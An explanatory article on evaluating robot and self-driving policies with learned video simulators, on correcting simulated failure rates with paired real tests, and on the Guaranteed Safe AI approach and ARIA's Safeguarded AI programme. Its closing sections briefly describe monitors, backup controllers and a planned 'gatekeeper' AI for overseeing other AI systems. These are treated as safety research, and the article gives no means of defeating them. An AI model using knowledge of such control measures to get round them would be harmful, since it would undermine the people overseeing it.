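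Small mistakes can build up because each generated image becomes the input for the next. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* found that, in long runs of existing video models, the robot's arm drifted out of position or objects lost their details. The policy also reacts to the mistakes. If the simulator shifts a cup by a centimetre, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the rest of the run continues from there.

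Developers accept these problems because a learned simulator can start from a photograph, while a conventional one takes a lot of work. Somebody has to build a digital copy of every object, set its friction and stiffness, and adjust the lighting until the images look real.

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and readings from *lidar*, which measures distances with a laser. Engineers can change the car's driving, the positions of other road users, and the weather. Waymo shows simulated cars encountering a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded street with furniture floating in it. The company says such tests create "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but its announcement contains no figures on how closely simulated drives match real ones.

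### Simulated and real success rates

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 by training it on recordings of robots. Given a starting image and a planned series of arm positions, the adapted model generates the images that four cameras should record next.

The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team then ran the same tests on real robots. Including later experiments, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

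The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were too low.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a large error. If three policies succeed in 90%, 70% and 50% of real runs and the simulator predicts 45%, 35% and 25%, the correlation and ranking are perfect, but every prediction is half the true value. Such predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy but not for a safety case, which depends on the failure rate itself. DeepMind's simulator erred on the cautious side, but another might make a policy look safer than it is.

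Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though based on only a handful of conditions. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so that test could hardly distinguish between them.

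Some of the generated videos showed physically impossible events. In one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects and runs longer than a minute are still difficult to simulate.

The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so while a pair of scissors lay inside. They reproduced both mistakes on a real robot with props. Even a simulator that is often wrong can be useful for this kind of search, because engineers can confirm each failure it finds with a real test, but they can't use this method to confirm that there are no failures.

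### Correcting the simulated failure rate

Engineers can correct a simulator's failure rate if they also run some real tests. For one set of conditions, let Y be 1 if the real system fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the same for the simulated system. Then Y = S + (Y − S), whatever the two values are. Averaging over all the conditions of use gives

real failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (Y − S)

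Engineers can estimate the first term on the right from simulated runs alone. The second term, the average disagreement between the simulator and reality, requires *paired runs*, in which they test the same conditions in both. They must choose those conditions at random from the ones the system will meet in use.

Suppose a delivery robot fails in 1,000 of a million simulated runs, or 0.10%. In 1,000 paired runs, the simulator misses three real failures, so Y − S is 1 each time, and predicts one failure that doesn't happen, so Y − S is −1. In the other 996 runs, the simulated and real outcomes match, so Y − S is 0. The average of Y − S is (3 − 1)/1,000, or 0.20%, and the corrected failure rate is 0.10% + 0.20% = 0.30%.

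The paired runs also show how uncertain this estimate is. The squared disagreement is 1 in four runs out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.004, and

standard error ≈ √(0.004 / 1,000) = 0.002, or 0.20 percentage points

The million simulated runs add only 0.003 points of uncertainty. A billion more would remove nearly all of that, but the 0.20 points from the 1,000 paired runs would remain. Halving the 0.20 would take about 4,000 paired runs.

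In this example the simulator may not have helped at all. If the paired runs contained no failures besides those four, the simulator predicted none of the three real ones. The 1,000 real runs alone would also give 0.30%, with a standard error of 0.17 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's 0.20. Suppose instead that the robot had failed in 30 of the paired runs and the simulator had predicted 27 of those failures, again missing three and predicting one that did not happen. The real runs alone would then have a standard error of 0.54 points, while the corrected estimate's would still be 0.20. Matching that without the simulator would take about 7,300 real runs.

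In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried this correction on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Their simulator used physical equations, but the correction uses only the outcomes, so it works for any simulator. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

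For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The team calculated that the simulator reduced the number of real tests needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%.

For a second policy the correlation was 0.59, and the saving was about 20%. Badithela and colleagues raised the number of extra simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped narrowing well before that. When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator apparently captured the extra difficulty of that position but could not predict which objects would cause trouble at the other three. A good correlation can therefore come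 from a few obvious differences between test conditions, which is a reason for caution about DeepMind's correlation of 0.86.

The correction is least useful for very rare failures. If a car fails once in a million runs, 1,000 paired runs will almost certainly contain no failures, so they can't show whether the simulator would have caught one. By the 3/p rule, showing that a simulator misses fewer than one failure per million runs takes about 3 million paired runs without a miss. The same number of real runs without a failure would directly support the claim that the car fails less than once per million runs. Waymo also can hardly arrange any paired runs in a tornado.

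### Shared blind spots

A simulator is most misleading when it is wrong in the same conditions where the system under test fails. Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of conditions, and the simulator shows success in 1% of conditions regardless of what the policy does. If that 1% is unrelated to where the policy fails, the simulator hides only one failure in 100, and the simulated failure rate is 0.099%. If the 1% includes every condition in which the policy fails, the simulated failure rate is zero.

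Training both on the same data makes this more likely. Suppose an engineer wants the rod's temperature to stay below 0.9. A controller trained only on sine-shaped heating has learned to predict the temperature by dividing the heating by π². When it has to heat the rod evenly, it chooses a strength of 8.8, because 8.8/π² is 0.89. A simulator trained on the same records uses the same rule, so it also gives 0.89, and the controller passes. But the middle of the real rod reaches 8.8/8, or 1.1. More tests in the learned simulator would repeat the mistake, but one run of the four-piece program would reveal it, because that program solves the heat balance instead of relying on the records.

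Developers can reduce the overlap by training the simulator on a wider range of data than the policy. In DeepMind's experiments, a policy told to pick up a pink brush, which was missing from its training data, reached for a banana instead. The simulator revealed this weakness, probably because Veo had learned from a much broader collection of videos. Waymo gives the same reason for using Genie 3, which lets it explore situations its own fleet has never encountered.

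Broader data may not cover every sensor, though. Ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so Waymo had to train the model to convert what it had learned from video into lidar output. If none of Waymo's cars has ever been near a tornado, no recording shows what their lidar would detect there. The generated readings may look plausible but be wrong in a way that affects how the car drives.

### Asking what would have happened

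Waymo also uses its simulator to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going. The recording can't show this because the car yielded.

Suppose that in every recorded encounter at a narrow gap, a car goes first only after the oncoming driver has slowed down, and so gets through safely. A simulator trained on these recordings might learn that going first *causes* oncoming drivers to slow down. It could reproduce every recorded encounter, but a policy that never yielded would never crash in the simulator. On a real road, that policy would eventually meet a driver who didn't slow down.

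Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, measured this kind of failure in simulators written by language models. A language model reads a description of a process, such as the handling of loan applications, and writes code to simulate it. The result is an ordinary program, not a neural network, and the usual test is whether it reproduces recorded outcomes.

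In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program ignored the recorded times and always used one day, so it reproduced the history perfectly. When asked what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second, its answer was a day late.

The team tested 62 programs written by two of Anthropic's Claude models on questions like this and compared their answers with those of separately checked simulators. Of the answers given, 277 (4.4%) were wrong. Requiring a program to reproduce the history of the run in question removed only 70 of them. Most of the 277 were answers to questions that changed the probability of a case taking one route or another, which had never varied in the records. In one example, six programs gave the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds, when the correct answer was 207,014.

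Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then tested each program on the kind of change its question involved. If the question was about one applicant's form, for instance, they made another applicant take an hour longer. The program's output had to change, but everything before the extra hour had to stay the same. Only five wrong answers passed these tests, which also rejected about 7% of the correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement over the history check came from one of the three systems for generating programs, so other systems may gain much less.

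When the rules changed to add a worker to one group, every program failed to reproduce the new records. The tests therefore blocked all the programs' answers, although about half were right. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude models helped write the reference simulator and its checker as well as the programs under test, so a misunderstanding common to all of them would not show up as an error.

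Engineers could run similar tests on a learned driving simulator, for example by making another car brake earlier and checking that nothing changes before the braking starts. But the strictest tests in the study relied on written rules, such as how many workers were available and when, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how drivers react to each other.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to write down the rules of the environment and prove that the system is safe under them. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the modeled world.

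The rod can show how such a proof works. Suppose a neural network sets the heater to a strength q once a minute, and the world model says that the rod's highest temperature T changes by

next T = 0.9T + 0.1q

The specification is that T never exceeds 1.5. A verifier has proved that the network never sets q above 1.4, and the rod starts at or below 1.4. After one minute, T is at most 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 1.4. The same calculation applies to every later minute, so T stays at or below 1.4 forever. The number 1.4 is a *certificate*, evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check.

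Suppose a hot pipe near the real rod adds 0.02 to its temperature every minute. With the heater at 1.4, the temperature climbs towards 1.6 and exceeds the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model left out the pipe.

Engineers can allow for such gaps by proving the property for a range of possible worlds. If unknown sources add up to 0.01 a minute, a rod at 1.5 goes to at most 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 1.5, so the limit still holds. To allow for 0.02, they must restrict the heater to 1.3. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but the product less useful, and somebody still has to justify the range.

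In the paired-run equation, the real failure rate is the failure rate in the model plus the average disagreement between model and reality. A proof can show that the failure rate in the model is zero or extremely small, but it gives no information about the disagreement.

### Whether the world model can be good enough

The argument Oreskes and her colleagues made about groundwater models also applies here. The surroundings of a car or a power station are an open system, in which no list of relevant influences is known to be complete. If the world model is a neural network trained on recordings, its developers also face the problems of shared blind spots and "what if" questions.

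Supporters of the approach accept that the model will be incomplete. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest such effort described here, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* says that the mathematical models should "soundly over approximate" the real system, meaning they should include every behaviour it could show and some it couldn't. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, adds a monitor that checks whether new observations fit the world model, and a backup controller. These are sensible precautions, but the monitor has to notice a problem early enough for the backup to act.

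Ammann also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Equations have an advantage over a learned simulator here, because an engineer can read the equation for the rod and ask whether anything else heats it, but can't do the same by reading millions of weights. The advantage shrinks if the world model becomes too large for anyone to read, so the programme is funding ways for people to review such models with help from AI.

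Writing the specification is also difficult. Ammann suggests limits such as a maximum probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and the programme treats these as questions for the people affected as well as engineers.

In January 2026, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that the science needed to assume that advanced AI systems are reliable probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure (reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*). He thought it might still be possible to control and limit the damage.

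ARIA's programme has changed a good deal since it began in 2024. The original plan was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. ARIA intended to spend £18 million on machine learning for the gatekeeper and to demonstrate the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It has since moved that money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the agency cancelled the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects in that area could continue to their planned end. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

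The programme's main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA says it made this change because AI has advanced faster than it expected, so risky systems may become openly available without any gatekeeper. The programme will therefore produce less evidence about whether world models of physical systems can be good enough. The change is not evidence against those models, because ARIA doesn't say they have failed.

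Software is easier to start with because people designed it and know the rules it follows. Ammann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Even this proof depends on assumptions about the processor that runs the code.

The programme still lists weather, climate and epidemics among its possible later applications. Ammann says that for models like these, the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A proof could show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict each other, but scientists would still need observations to find out whether the model is right.
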